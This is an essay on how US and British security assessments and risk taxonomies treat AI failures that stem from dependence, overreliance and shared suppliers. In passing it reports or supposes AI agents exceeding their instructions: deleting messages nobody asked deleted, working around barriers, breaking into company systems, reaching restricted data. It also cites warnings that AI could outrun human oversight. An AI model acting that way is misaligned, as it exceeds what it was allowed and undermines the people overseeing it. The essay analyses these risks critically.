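# How national security assessments treat failures caused by dependence on AI

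## Threats, risks and what it means to depend on AI

In national security assessments, governments describe the dangers facing a country and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. Many assessments now discuss artificial intelligence (AI), mostly its hostile use, such as criminals using chatbots to write more convincing scam messages or foreign states automating their hacking. A smaller part of the discussion concerns reliance on AI. Armed forces, ministries and power companies hand work to AI systems, which sometimes fail even when no one has attacked them. If an organisation can no longer do that work itself, the failure becomes a security problem.

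Whether a failure caused by dependence on AI appears in an official document depends a good deal on the type of document and on what "threat" and "risk" mean in it.

### Threats and risks

The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* defines a risk as a situation that exposes people to detrimental impacts, and a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". Threats are therefore a subset of risks. A flood is a risk, as is a faulty software update that grounds an airline. A foreign intelligence service's plan to ground the same airline is also a threat, because it involves malicious intent. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* makes the same distinction, separating accidents and natural hazards from the actions of people who seek to do harm.

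American usage is less consistent. In its lexicon of risk terms, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) notes that a threat has both intent and capability, which is close to the British sense. Yet FEMA, the federal emergency agency, uses a definition of "threat" from the same lexicon that covers natural occurrences as well as people. The lexicon also includes the term "accidental hazard" for a source of harm that involves no enemy and comes from negligence, error or unintended failure. An AI system that mistakes an airliner for a missile is an accidental hazard.

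The narrow sense of "threat" is more useful for sorting AI failures because analysts judge the likelihood of attacks differently, by studying the attacker. ProtectUK, a British police website on terrorism, lists available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities, their intentions, and timescale as the factors behind the national terrorism threat level. The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the 2023 edition of the register, describes a similar method for malicious risks. Officials combine an actor's intent to attack, the actor's capability and the target's vulnerability into one percentage.

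Of intent, capability and vulnerability, only vulnerability applies to the system that misidentified the airliner. The system has no hostile intent, and it makes little sense to ask about its capability to carry out an attack that nobody planned. The usual tools of an intelligence agency are also of little use, because there are no communications to intercept and no informant to recruit.

Attackers adapt, too. DHS files deliberate human threats under "adaptive risk", on the grounds that people change their behaviour in response to protective measures. A faulty sensor does not go looking for a way round the new safeguard. (AI agents strain this distinction somewhat, since an agent can work around a barrier in pursuit of its task without anyone intending harm.)

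A risk register can include dangers that nobody intends. For accidents and natural hazards, UK departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that a given scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. The UK Government calls the result a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning. A hospital without electricity, for example, needs generators whether a saboteur or a blown transformer cut the supply. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists "digital resilience failure" as a new entry, which officials added with the global IT outage of July 2024 in mind. A defective software update caused that outage, with no attacker involved.

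Risk registers still fit AI failures imperfectly. A register works best for an event that has a beginning and a probability that can be estimated, and the record of AI failures is short. The UK Government lists AI among its chronic risks, which are long-term and continuous. It assesses these separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* because probability scoring suits them less well.

A threat assessment can also include dependence on AI, but indirectly, as a vulnerability that an enemy might exploit. When there is no enemy, the same dependence is easy to leave out, even though a system failure would have the same consequences.

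### Four kinds of official document

Intelligence agencies write threat assessments, mainly for people who make policy or run operations. The best-known public one is the US Annual Threat Assessment, which an act of Congress requires. It is written for policymakers, soldiers and domestic law enforcement, and looks mainly at the next year (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). According to its introduction, every threat in it requires a robust intelligence response. This criterion filters out problems that need other responses, such as a weakness in a government's own software, which needs testing, spare staff and a second supplier.

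Central government produces national risk registers, and individual departments assess the risks they are responsible for. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment. It is intended for people who prepare for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. It has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Officials assess each as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two years ahead for malicious risks, because malicious actors' plans change faster than those hazards do.

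Sector risk assessments cover one part of national life or several in turn. The agency responsible for the sector, or for a type of hazard within it, usually writes them. The *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, has a sector-by-sector annex. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) covers only health. It uses techniques from the national assessment, looks five years ahead, and is written for people who plan the response to outbreaks and other health emergencies. At least in principle, a sector assessment can examine particular control rooms and suppliers, while a national register has to stay general.

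Technical guidance is the most practical of the four. Cyber security agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American CISA, write it for the engineers and managers who build, buy and run systems. It generally has no forecasting horizon. It covers what to do now and applies until the agency replaces it. It can address reliance on AI without naming an adversary or estimating probabilities. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) is a similar document from outside the security agencies, a guide to spotting and reducing the unintended consequences of adopting AI. The team that wrote it had faced this problem themselves, having built Assist, a text-generating tool for British government communicators.

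A threat assessment may omit AI failures because its writers thought another body was responsible for them. The same omission from a risk register is harder to excuse, because a register is meant to include accidents.

### How analysts express likelihood

British intelligence analysts mostly write probabilities in words, and a standard scale called the probability yardstick fixes what the words mean. It comes from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation dates from 2005 and heads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version:

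| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

A "realistic possibility" is a little less likely than not. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three, though the word may sound like a dismissal. There are gaps between the probability bands, so an analyst whose own estimate is 7% has to choose the band above or the band below.

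The yardstick uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look more exact than it is. It is also meant to stop analysts from using vague words like "might", and PHIA asks them to explain any other probability wording they use. In their generative AI assessment, UK officials judged it "unlikely" that AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. Readers can check that judgement against the table, but not the claim that careless use by a large organisation "could" lead to cascading failures, because officials gave no likelihood for it.

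Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement separately from the likelihood of the event. Confidence is high, moderate or low, depending on how good their information is, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. An analyst can judge an AI failure likely but have low confidence in that judgement because the evidence is thin or the technology is changing quickly.

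Risk registers score likelihood from 1 to 5, with each step about five times as likely as the one below. The top score starts at 25% because all the events in the register are fairly improbable. An event with a 30% chance therefore gets the highest score, though an intelligence analyst would call it "unlikely". The register also assesses attacks over two years and accidents over five. A 5% chance works out to about 2.5% a year over two years but about 1% a year over five, so an attack and an accident can sit in the same square of the register's chart even though the attack is more than twice as likely in any given year.

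### Use, dependence and overreliance

A hypothetical office triages intercepted messages, deciding which matter today and which can wait. Its forty readers get through 200 messages each per day, enough to cover the 8,000 that come in. Management then buys an AI system that sorts the messages by importance. If the system goes down, the readers can go back to reading everything, a bit less efficiently, so the office uses AI but doesn't depend on it.

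Three years later, thirty-four of the readers have retired or moved to other posts, nobody has replaced them, and traffic has grown to 30,000 messages a day. The remaining six can read 1,200, or 4%. If the system stops, they read whichever 4% they pick up. If it sorts badly, the messages that matter are among the 96% nobody reads. The office now depends on AI, because it can no longer do the task adequately or in time when the system is wrong or unavailable. This may well have happened without anyone deciding it, through a series of vacancies that seemed not worth filling.

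Overreliance means trusting an AI system's output more than its reliability warrants, and people can depend on a system without overrelying on it. Suppose the six readers spend 900 of their daily readings on the top-ranked messages and 300 on a random draw from the remaining 29,100. They depend on the system completely, but the random draw gives them a rough idea of what it misses. If one in a hundred of the low-ranked messages mattered, the system would miss 291 important messages a day, and a draw of 300 would still include none of them about one day in twenty. A week of draws with no important messages would be much more reassuring than a single day's.

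This checking takes a quarter of the office's reading time, so it is an obvious thing to cut in a busy month. Once the six stop drawing from the low-ranked pile and act as if it held nothing of interest, they are overrelying on the system. Their trust would be warranted if the system happened to be perfect, but they can no longer find out whether it is. The original forty could also have overrelied on it, by reading only the top of the list when they had time to read all of it.

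*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It treats overreliance as something people do rather than feel, so a reader who distrusts the ranking but follows it to save time can still overrely. It distinguishes this from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which people substitute the machine for their own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other, and both can erode skills. Rehiring thirty-four people at the triage office might therefore not restore the old capacity, at least not quickly, if the skill of reading raw traffic left with the people who had it.

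Dependence is not bad in itself. People got slower at mental arithmetic once they had calculators, but as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, one can argue that this hardly matters, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and the stakes are usually low. AI that sorts intercepted messages is less reliable than a calculator, and the stakes are higher. How much a government should worry about relying on a system depends on how that system can fail and what happens when it does. There are four possible types of failure, and the triage office could suffer any of them.

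1. Wrong output in untested conditions: the people under surveillance switch to a dialect that the developers never tried, and the system puts their messages at the bottom.
2. Wrong output that people accept: a reader comes across a low-ranked message that looks urgent, and leaves it because the system ranked it low.
3. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions: an agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps and acts on other systems with little human input. The office tells one to sort the messages, and it also deletes the low-ranked ones to free up storage.
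4. Loss of a shared service: the company that runs the system has an outage, and every other agency that bought from the same company loses its triage on the same morning.

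## What intelligence agencies say about reliance on AI

Intelligence agencies now talk about AI a good deal, mostly about how hostile states, terrorists and criminals use it. When they discuss their own governments' use of AI, they tend to warn that humans must stay in control. That warning applies to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, but it has little to do with a system that ranks messages badly, a reader who trusts the ranking, or a supplier whose service goes down.

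### The US Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026

The 34-page 2026 assessment has a passage of about 370 words on AI, on pages 12 and 13, in a chapter that also covers quantum computing. A little under half of the passage is about competition with other countries. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes China as the most capable competitor, says it aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, and notes that few regions can make the advanced chips that the largest models depend on. Most of the rest lists things AI can do, such as influencing the choice of targets in recent wars and helping intelligence analysts make sense of huge datasets.

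Two sentences, 42 words in all, are about the dangers of using AI. In one, the agencies call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. The other follows a list of applications that includes targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis. The agencies write that these applications carry risks and need "careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment.

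The agencies name no failure more specific than "AI autonomy", which could mean a drone that picks its own targets or a program that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. They don't say what would cause such a failure, how likely it is, or what would happen next, all of which a reader needs to know to act on the warning. The timing is also odd, because they want engineers to reduce the risk before broad deployment but report a few lines earlier that armed forces have already used AI in targeting.

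A specific warning, which readers could test or disagree with, would be, for example, that image-recognition software trained on desert footage will probably misidentify vehicles in a forest, and that a commander with ten seconds to decide will probably fire anyway.

In the chapter that covers AI, the agencies are more specific about quantum computing, another fast-changing technology, than about the risks of AI. They explain that no country has yet built a quantum computer able to break current encryption, and that such a machine would expose financial, medical and government information. They list the technical obstacles and admit that the timing is unclear. They give no mechanism, consequence or statement of uncertainty for the risks of AI, which is already in use on battlefields. Elsewhere they attach "probably" and "almost certainly" to dozens of judgements, and they forecast that the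 number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

Part of the reason may be that both sentences about the dangers of AI are advice, and one can't attach a probability to "it is essential". Advice is also strange in this kind of document. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*, an opinion piece defending the 2026 edition, describes intelligence assessments as policy-neutral, meant to inform decisions without prescribing them. By that standard, the agencies should have estimated how often humans lose control of AI systems and let others say that control is essential.

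The assessment discusses dependence in cases where an adversary could gain from it. The agencies expect China to keep the United States dependent on it for critical minerals, drug ingredients and drones while reducing its own dependence on the United States for semiconductors and AI. They also write that growing reliance on digital systems gives attackers more weaknesses to exploit in satellite services. They describe AI that helps analysts with large datasets, which is roughly what the hypothetical triage office bought, as a benefit. They do not discuss what happens to an intelligence service that can no longer read its own traffic without AI.

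### The Director's testimony

Tulsi Gabbard presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March 2026 as Director of National Intelligence, the head of the US intelligence community. She was blunter than the written text. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, said humans must remain in control of how AI is used and of machines that may "autonomously violate the interests of the American people", and that "AI adoption at scale across the spectrum of usage poses serious risks."

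The word "serious" was a late addition. In the prepared remarks, which ODNI published as *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), AI adoption at scale only "poses risks". The addition was probably not a slip, because Gabbard (2026) used the word again before the House committee the next day, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*. She told both committees that she was conveying the intelligence community's assessment, not her own opinions. In the written assessment, though, the agencies ask for serious analysis of AI's risks without describing the risks as serious.

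Gabbard's sentence about adoption is the closest that American intelligence came in March to a warning about dependence. She seems to have meant adoption of everybody's AI, including American systems, though this isn't entirely clear. In her prepared remarks, the sentence begins "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", which may be missing a "not". With or without the "not", the sentence separates the risks of adoption from the question of who wins the race, and "across the spectrum of usage" also suggests that she meant more than Chinese AI. But the written assessment describes "AI adoption at scale" as something that China is driving at home and abroad. Before the House, Gabbard's sentence came straight after one about China's ambitions, so a listener could have taken it as a warning about the spread of Chinese AI.

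On that broader reading, Gabbard raised the right subject but didn't identify the problem with it. An organization can adopt AI widely without depending on it, and the triage office came to depend on AI only after most of its readers had left. A warning about dependence would have to cover the people, skills and backup systems that disappear after adoption, and Gabbard didn't mention any of these. Her next sentence was about weapons design and targeting, and about "likely threats that could manifest on the battlefield", where "could" removes most of the force of "likely".

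Gabbard gave much more detail about attackers' use of AI. The written assessment's section on cyber threats does not mention AI, but she told the senators that it would probably accelerate those threats. She described an August 2025 operation in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. She did not describe a comparable case in which an AI system failed while its owner was using it.

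### What changed between 2024 and 2026

US intelligence agencies gave AI much more prominence in 2026 than in the two previous years, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In 2024, the agencies described AI as "moving into its industrial age". They said it might help develop new chemical weapons, and warned that authoritarian governments would use it to produce fake content and to watch and coerce their own populations. In 2025, they noted Russian deepfakes without describing their purpose or effects, and focused more on Russia's use of AI against drones and China's national strategy for AI.

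The agencies then dropped AI-made disinformation from the 2026 edition. The word "disinformation" appears there once, without reference to AI, in a list of Russian tools that also includes sabotage and energy market manipulation. Defense One contrasts this with the 2024 hearing, where a State Department intelligence official warned that generative AI would make election interference cheaper, and the CIA director described AI-generated videos meant to inspire lone attackers.

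Misinformation's absence from the assessment does not show that the danger had gone away. Defense One notes that over the previous two years the Republican party and the Trump administration had dismantled efforts against misinformation by social media companies, universities and others. Gabbard told both committees that the assessment followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. Allies continued to warn about misinformation. In December 2026 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said she expected more of it from Russia as "AI scales personalised manipulation", according to LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*. A subject can therefore leave the assessment because the government has lost interest in it, so the near-absence of dependence on AI is weak evidence of how dangerous the agencies think it is.

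The warning about autonomy may be new in 2026. Defense One reports no such warning from the 2024 or 2025 edition, but a news article can't cover everything in two long documents. If the warning is new, American intelligence agencies went in two years from expressing no public concern about losing control of AI to expressing it briefly and in general terms.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

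The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies published a joint appeal to business leaders, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which is almost entirely about attackers. The agency heads expect the most advanced AI models to transform hacking within months, mainly by shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise describes the appeal as a response to AI that finds and exploits flaws at unprecedented speed.

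This warning is more specific than the one in the American assessment. It predicts what will happen and roughly when, and lists steps company directors can take, such as installing security updates faster and replacing software that its maker no longer supports. It is less detailed about its evidence. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* points out that the agencies cite no classified sources for their timetable.

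The Five Eyes agencies also want defenders to use more AI. They write that organisations that build it into their security work can find weaknesses earlier, watch for unusual behaviour and respond to incidents faster. This is probably good advice, since a human team can't easily keep up with automated attacks. But it also means handing over a task in which mistakes are hard to see, because if monitoring software overlooks an intruder, the log looks the same as if there had been none. The agencies don't suggest a way to measure what the AI misses, or recommend keeping enough trained people to do the monitoring without it.

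They come closest to discussing dependence in one line of the core principles: "Resilience cannot depend on a single solution or technology." On a generous reading, this covers AI, and an organisation that followed it would keep a second way of detecting intruders in case the first one failed. But the next sentence recommends "defense in depth", the long-standing practice of putting several barriers in an attacker's way, so this line is probably about attackers too. Defense in depth can still leave an organisation dependent on a single technology. For example, three AI security products may look like three barriers, but if they run on the same underlying model, one bad update could disable all of them.

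The NSA, the American agency in the group, was still writing about foreign actors in September. According to its *News & Highlights* (2026), it joined the FBI and CISA in accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale "distilling" of American AI models, which means using their outputs to train other models.

### The British agencies

Much of what British intelligence chiefs say about AI is said in speeches and private briefings, and some of it is reported second-hand. In April 2023 Jeremy Fleming, then head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, briefed the Cabinet on the risks of AI. Downing Street disclosed little about the briefing, and the risk it gave as an example was disinformation, according to The Independent's *GCHQ chief’s warning to ministers over risks of AI* (2023).

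In October 2026 the heads of GCHQ, MI6 and MI5 briefed the Cabinet together. The public account comes from *The Times*, whose report the Saudi newspaper Okaz relayed. The three chiefs warned that AI could become one of the greatest threats to national security in the coming years, amid fears that hostile states, terrorist groups and extremists would exploit it. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, told ministers that it was the most important thing for them to think about. The briefing was part of a roughly annual review of threats, and no imminent danger had prompted it. Okaz mentions incidents in which autonomous AI models broke into companies' systems, but as background to the government's worries, not as something the chiefs told ministers.

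Okaz also reports that security tests over the summer found 407 vulnerabilities in nine government bodies. One of them, rated critical, would have let an attacker change the code behind a major digital service. A bad update or a coding assistant's mistake could also change that code. Testers looking for ways to break in will find some of the weaknesses that could cause accidents, but only those an attacker could also exploit.

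McCallum has gone further in his annual speeches than the account of the Cabinet briefing suggests. In October 2025 he described how would-be terrorists use AI for propaganda, weapons research and finding targets. Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează* reports that he then said AI might never "want" to harm anyone, but that ignoring its potential to do so would be reckless. According to BNT's *Британските шпиони започват операция „Изкуствен интелект“*, he also called for preparing for autonomous systems that act without human oversight and may get out of control. This was unusual for the head of a security service, because the British government's definition of a threat excludes dangers without intent.

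A year later he announced that MI5 had set up an AI threat assessment centre, AITAC. It draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests advanced models. El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني* describes its task as ranking AI threats and giving departments a single shared assessment, so that they stop contradicting one another. The government will decide how to respond to the threats. McCallum wants the centre to separate empty scares from reality, according to Diena.lt's *MI5 vadovas*. MI5's two earlier centres of this kind assess terrorism and hostile states. It is unclear whether AITAC will also cover failures caused by dependence on AI, such as a benefits office being unable to pay anyone when its AI supplier has an outage. The examples McCallum gave were biological weapons, drones and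 terrorists' reconnaissance.

In a speech in Doha in December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, spoke mostly about hostile uses of AI, such as new weapons, attacks on infrastructure and broken encryption. She also said that "imminent recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds more capable AI, could take the technology "beyond our ability to oversee or control", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. She described MI6 as an early adopter of AI and urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions. The press accounts of her speech contain nothing about how MI6 would cope if its own AI failed.

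A few days earlier, the AI Security Institute had given a similar warning in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The institute is not an intelligence agency, but it stated its uncertainty more carefully than the agencies did. It said it "remain[s] highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). Its reason, which Burnham read out to MPs, was that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is speeding up, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports.

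The table applies the same four questions to each of these warnings about AI that does harm with no enemy behind it.

| Source of the warning | What fails | Cause | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | "AI autonomy" | None given | None given | None given |
| Gabbard, March 2026 | Machines act against American interests | None given | "May" | None given |
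| McCallum, October 2025 (BNT) | Autonomous systems slip out of control | No human oversight | None given | Harm of an unspecified kind |
| Metreweli, December 2026 (CBS News) | Capabilities outrun oversight | AI that improves AI | Cause "imminent", failure unrated | None given |
| AI Security Institute, November 2026 (LBC) | Capabilities outrun oversight | AI companies build models with AI | "Could", with high uncertainty | "Significant consequences for harm" |

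All five concern machines that escape human control. This may be because such a machine somewhat resembles an enemy, and intelligence agencies have concepts and staff for dealing with actors. McCallum said in 2026 that humanity had never before faced an actor more intelligent than itself, and Gabbard described machines that "violate" American interests, as a hostile state might. The table omits wrong answers and outages, which do not look like the work of an actor. It also omits tasks that people have forgotten how to do.

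### Should intelligence agencies assess failures at home?

This pattern makes sense because the agencies' job is to watch foreign actors. In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community describes its role as early warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". Satellites and informants can't show whether a federal department tested its software properly, but the department's own engineers can find out by asking. Domestic departments already do some of this work, and DHS, for example, has categories for AI failures in infrastructure.

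Intelligence agencies also have a political reason not to assess a government's use of AI. That use is a policy, so they would be judging their employer's work. They might also be judging their own, since they use AI themselves. Attacks are also taking up a lot of attention. LBC reported that Burnham told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Agencies have limited staff, so it makes sense for them to focus on attacks, which only they can investigate.

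This defence is weaker than it looks, because American intelligence agencies don't keep to the boundary. In their 2026 assessment, they discuss the spread of Ebola and mpox in Africa, and extreme weather as a cause of migration. They also warn that advances in biotechnology could lead to the accidental release of pathogens, an unintended technical failure. If a laboratory accident belongs in a threat assessment, it is hard to see why an AI accident of similar size would not.

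The agencies' warnings about AI also give a false impression, because a senator who hears that adoption at scale poses "serious risks" may reasonably assume that somebody has worked out what they are. If the agencies regard this as a job for domestic departments, they could say so in one sentence, and Congress would know whom to ask. The division of labour is a little easier to see in Britain, where it was the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who warned in October 2026 about the consequences of "failures or malicious use", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines* reports that he also told journalists about an AI agent that had got into restricted data in Australia although "its task was benign".

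Outside critics have put little pressure on the American agencies to say more about dependence on AI. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, complain that the assessment underestimates America's adversaries, but approve of its treatment of AI as something that strengthens them. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the assessment as evidence that Washington sees AI as a contest between great powers, and expects it to increase pressure for spending on research and chips. Defense One's complaint is about disinformation. All of them want a better account of America's adversaries or of the AI race. More spending on that race would presumably speed up adoption and so increase dependence.

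Even if intelligence agencies should only look abroad, they have left out the danger to the United States from failures in the AI systems that foreign governments rely on. The agencies warn that Chinese military and coast guard activity around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, could lead to an accident and unintended escalation. They also report that AI already influences targeting in war. A Chinese AI system could cause such an accident by mistaking a Japanese patrol boat for an attacker. Only an intelligence service is well placed to find out how far Chinese officers trust such a system and whether they could manage without it, but the AI passage of the 2026 assessment covers neither question.

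## How official documents classify AI failures

American and British departments have written at least six schemes for classifying the ways AI can do harm. The schemes cover accidents as well as attacks, so they can include failures that the intelligence agencies leave out. Each scheme classifies these failures differently, which can determine who investigates a failure and what they fix.

### A power cut with three causes

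A hypothetical power cut makes the schemes easier to compare. A regional grid operator uses an AI model to forecast the next day's electricity demand and schedules its power stations to match. The developer trained the model on data from fifteen winters in which the temperature never fell below −12 °C. One night the temperature falls to −21 °C. The model forecasts a peak of 52,000 megawatts (MW), and the operator schedules that much generation plus its usual reserve of 3,000 MW. Demand reaches 60,000 MW, so the grid is 5,000 MW short.

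The control room had two chances to cover the gap. An engineer, the last of a team of six forecasters, had done a rough calculation by hand and got 57,000 MW. With the reserve, that would have been just enough, but her colleagues went with the model because it had been right all winter. The grid can also usually import 5,000 MW from its neighbours in a cold spell, but they had bought their forecasts from the same supplier, made the same mistake and had nothing to spare. The control room cut off one district after another to keep the rest of the grid running.

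Three conditions combined to cause the power cut, without any attack. The model had not been trained on such cold weather, control room staff trusted it, and neighbours relied on the same supplier. If any one of these had been different, the power would have stayed on.

### Sorting by whether there was an attacker

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal agencies that look after critical infrastructure, such as power and water, to assess the risks of AI there every year. CISA, which is part of DHS, gave them three categories to start from that December. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, reproduces the official definitions. In plainer words they are:

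1. Attacks using AI. Someone uses AI to plan, automate or scale up an attack on infrastructure, for example by tricking staff into revealing sensitive information.
2. Attacks targeting AI systems. Someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure so that it does damage.
3. Failures in AI design and implementation. An AI system malfunctions or behaves in unintended ways because of flaws in its planning, structure, implementation or execution.

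The power cut belongs in the third category, along with every other accident. In April 2024, DHS divided this category further in guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. The subtypes include over-reliance and under-reliance on AI, brittleness, statistical bias, and problems with maintenance and the supply chain, according to *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability as common failures.

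Brittleness usually means that a system works well in familiar conditions and badly outside them, as the forecast did at −21 °C. Over-reliance describes what happened in the control room. Inscrutability, the difficulty of seeing why a system produced a given output, may explain why the engineer lost the argument. She could show her colleagues her arithmetic, but nobody could look inside the model to see that its forecast was a guess. The supply chain subtype might cover the shared supplier if read broadly.

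DHS usefully includes under-reliance as an error alongside over-reliance. On an ordinary winter night the model is probably more accurate than a hand calculation, and a control room that overruled it every time would waste fuel. Trusting the machine less is therefore not enough, and operators need to match their trust to its reliability.

The subtypes in the DHS scheme cover most of what went wrong. But readers who see only the three main categories will assume that "failures in AI design and implementation" refers to software. Over-reliance is mainly something people do, and a programmer can't do much about it.

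The DHS guidelines also list ten kinds of beneficial use, including forecasting. GAO reports that the agencies found more than 150 beneficial uses in their sectors, mostly in work that was already partly automated. One agency proposed redundant systems as a safeguard, along with kill switches in case an attacker compromised the AI. A kill switch suits the first two DHS categories better than the third. If the control room had switched the model off, it would still have needed a forecast, and only one engineer there could still make one.

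The Department of Energy published its own assessment in April 2024, which its office for energy-sector cyber security and emergencies announced in *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). The assessment used four categories: unintentional failure modes, attacks on AI, hostile applications of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. The middle two correspond closely to the DHS categories for attacks. The fourth is new as a main heading and covers cases where an operator does everything right but still installs software that someone tampered with earlier.

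The power cut falls under unintentional failure modes. The fourth category, supply chain compromise, would not normally cover the neighbours' part in it, even though all the grids had the same supplier, because "compromise" usually means tampering and the supplier made an honest mistake. An official who applied these categories strictly would therefore record a supply chain problem if a saboteur had altered the model, but not if the supplier had trained it on too few cold nights, although the grids would be equally short of power in both cases.

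The DHS categories have a related weakness. If it emerged three weeks later that an intruder had fed the model false temperature readings, the event would move from the third category to the second, even though nothing about the control room or the neighbours had changed. Nobody could have known on the night which category applied.

Classifying failures by attacker still makes sense for police and intelligence officers, because their job is to pursue attackers and a failure caused by poor training doesn't involve one. The grid operator needs a plan for running the grid without the model, whatever caused the failure.

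Neither American scheme is certain to last. DHS kept its three categories through 2024, using them in a revised template for the agencies in August and in a framework it released in November for cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure owners. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes the framework as a set of recommendations. GAO, which had found gaps in the first assessments, reports that DHS planned further guidance by the end of March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its requirement for annual assessments. It is unclear whether any agency still uses the categories.

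The same Department of Energy office now has a programme to promote AI for energy security. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes the programme and links it to the race for global dominance in AI. It calls AI "integral" to how the energy sector plans, operates, monitors and defends critical infrastructure. The department may well still think in terms of its four categories, but it is unclear whether they are still policy. If AI is integral to running the grid, the first category matters more now than it did in 2024.

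### Listing causes side by side

The US Department of Defense includes both attacks and accidents in its definition of failure for autonomous weapons, in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023), which compared the two versions, describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

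A failure, in the directive's glossary, is roughly a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed. The glossary then gives examples of causes, which Human Rights Watch found to be the same in both versions. They run together in one long sentence, but they fall into four groups:

- The people: human error, and failures in the interaction between human and machine.
- The machine: malfunctions, degraded communications and software coding errors.
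- The enemy: cyber attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing (sending false signals), decoys and other countermeasures.
- The surroundings: unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

The department's purpose was to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the term refers to the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. An air defence battery that shoots down an airliner has therefore failed whether an enemy spoofed its radar, a programmer made an error or the crew misread a screen. Investigators can call it a failure without finding out who was to blame, and they can list more than one cause because the definition doesn't require a single one.

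This list fits the power cut better than the DHS and Department of Energy categories do, although a demand forecast is not a weapon. The record cold is an unanticipated situation, and the control room's trust in the model is a failure of human-machine interaction. The list still doesn't cover the shared supplier, because it mentions supply chains only as something an enemy infiltrates.

The list is also dated. In 2012, "software coding errors" was a reasonable name for what goes wrong inside a program, but a model that learns from data can fail without a coding error. The code behind the demand forecast did what its programmers intended, and the flaw was in the training data, which came from fifteen mild winters. "Unanticipated situations" partly covers this failure, but it attributes the failure to the weather, which a developer might have anticipated by checking older temperature records.

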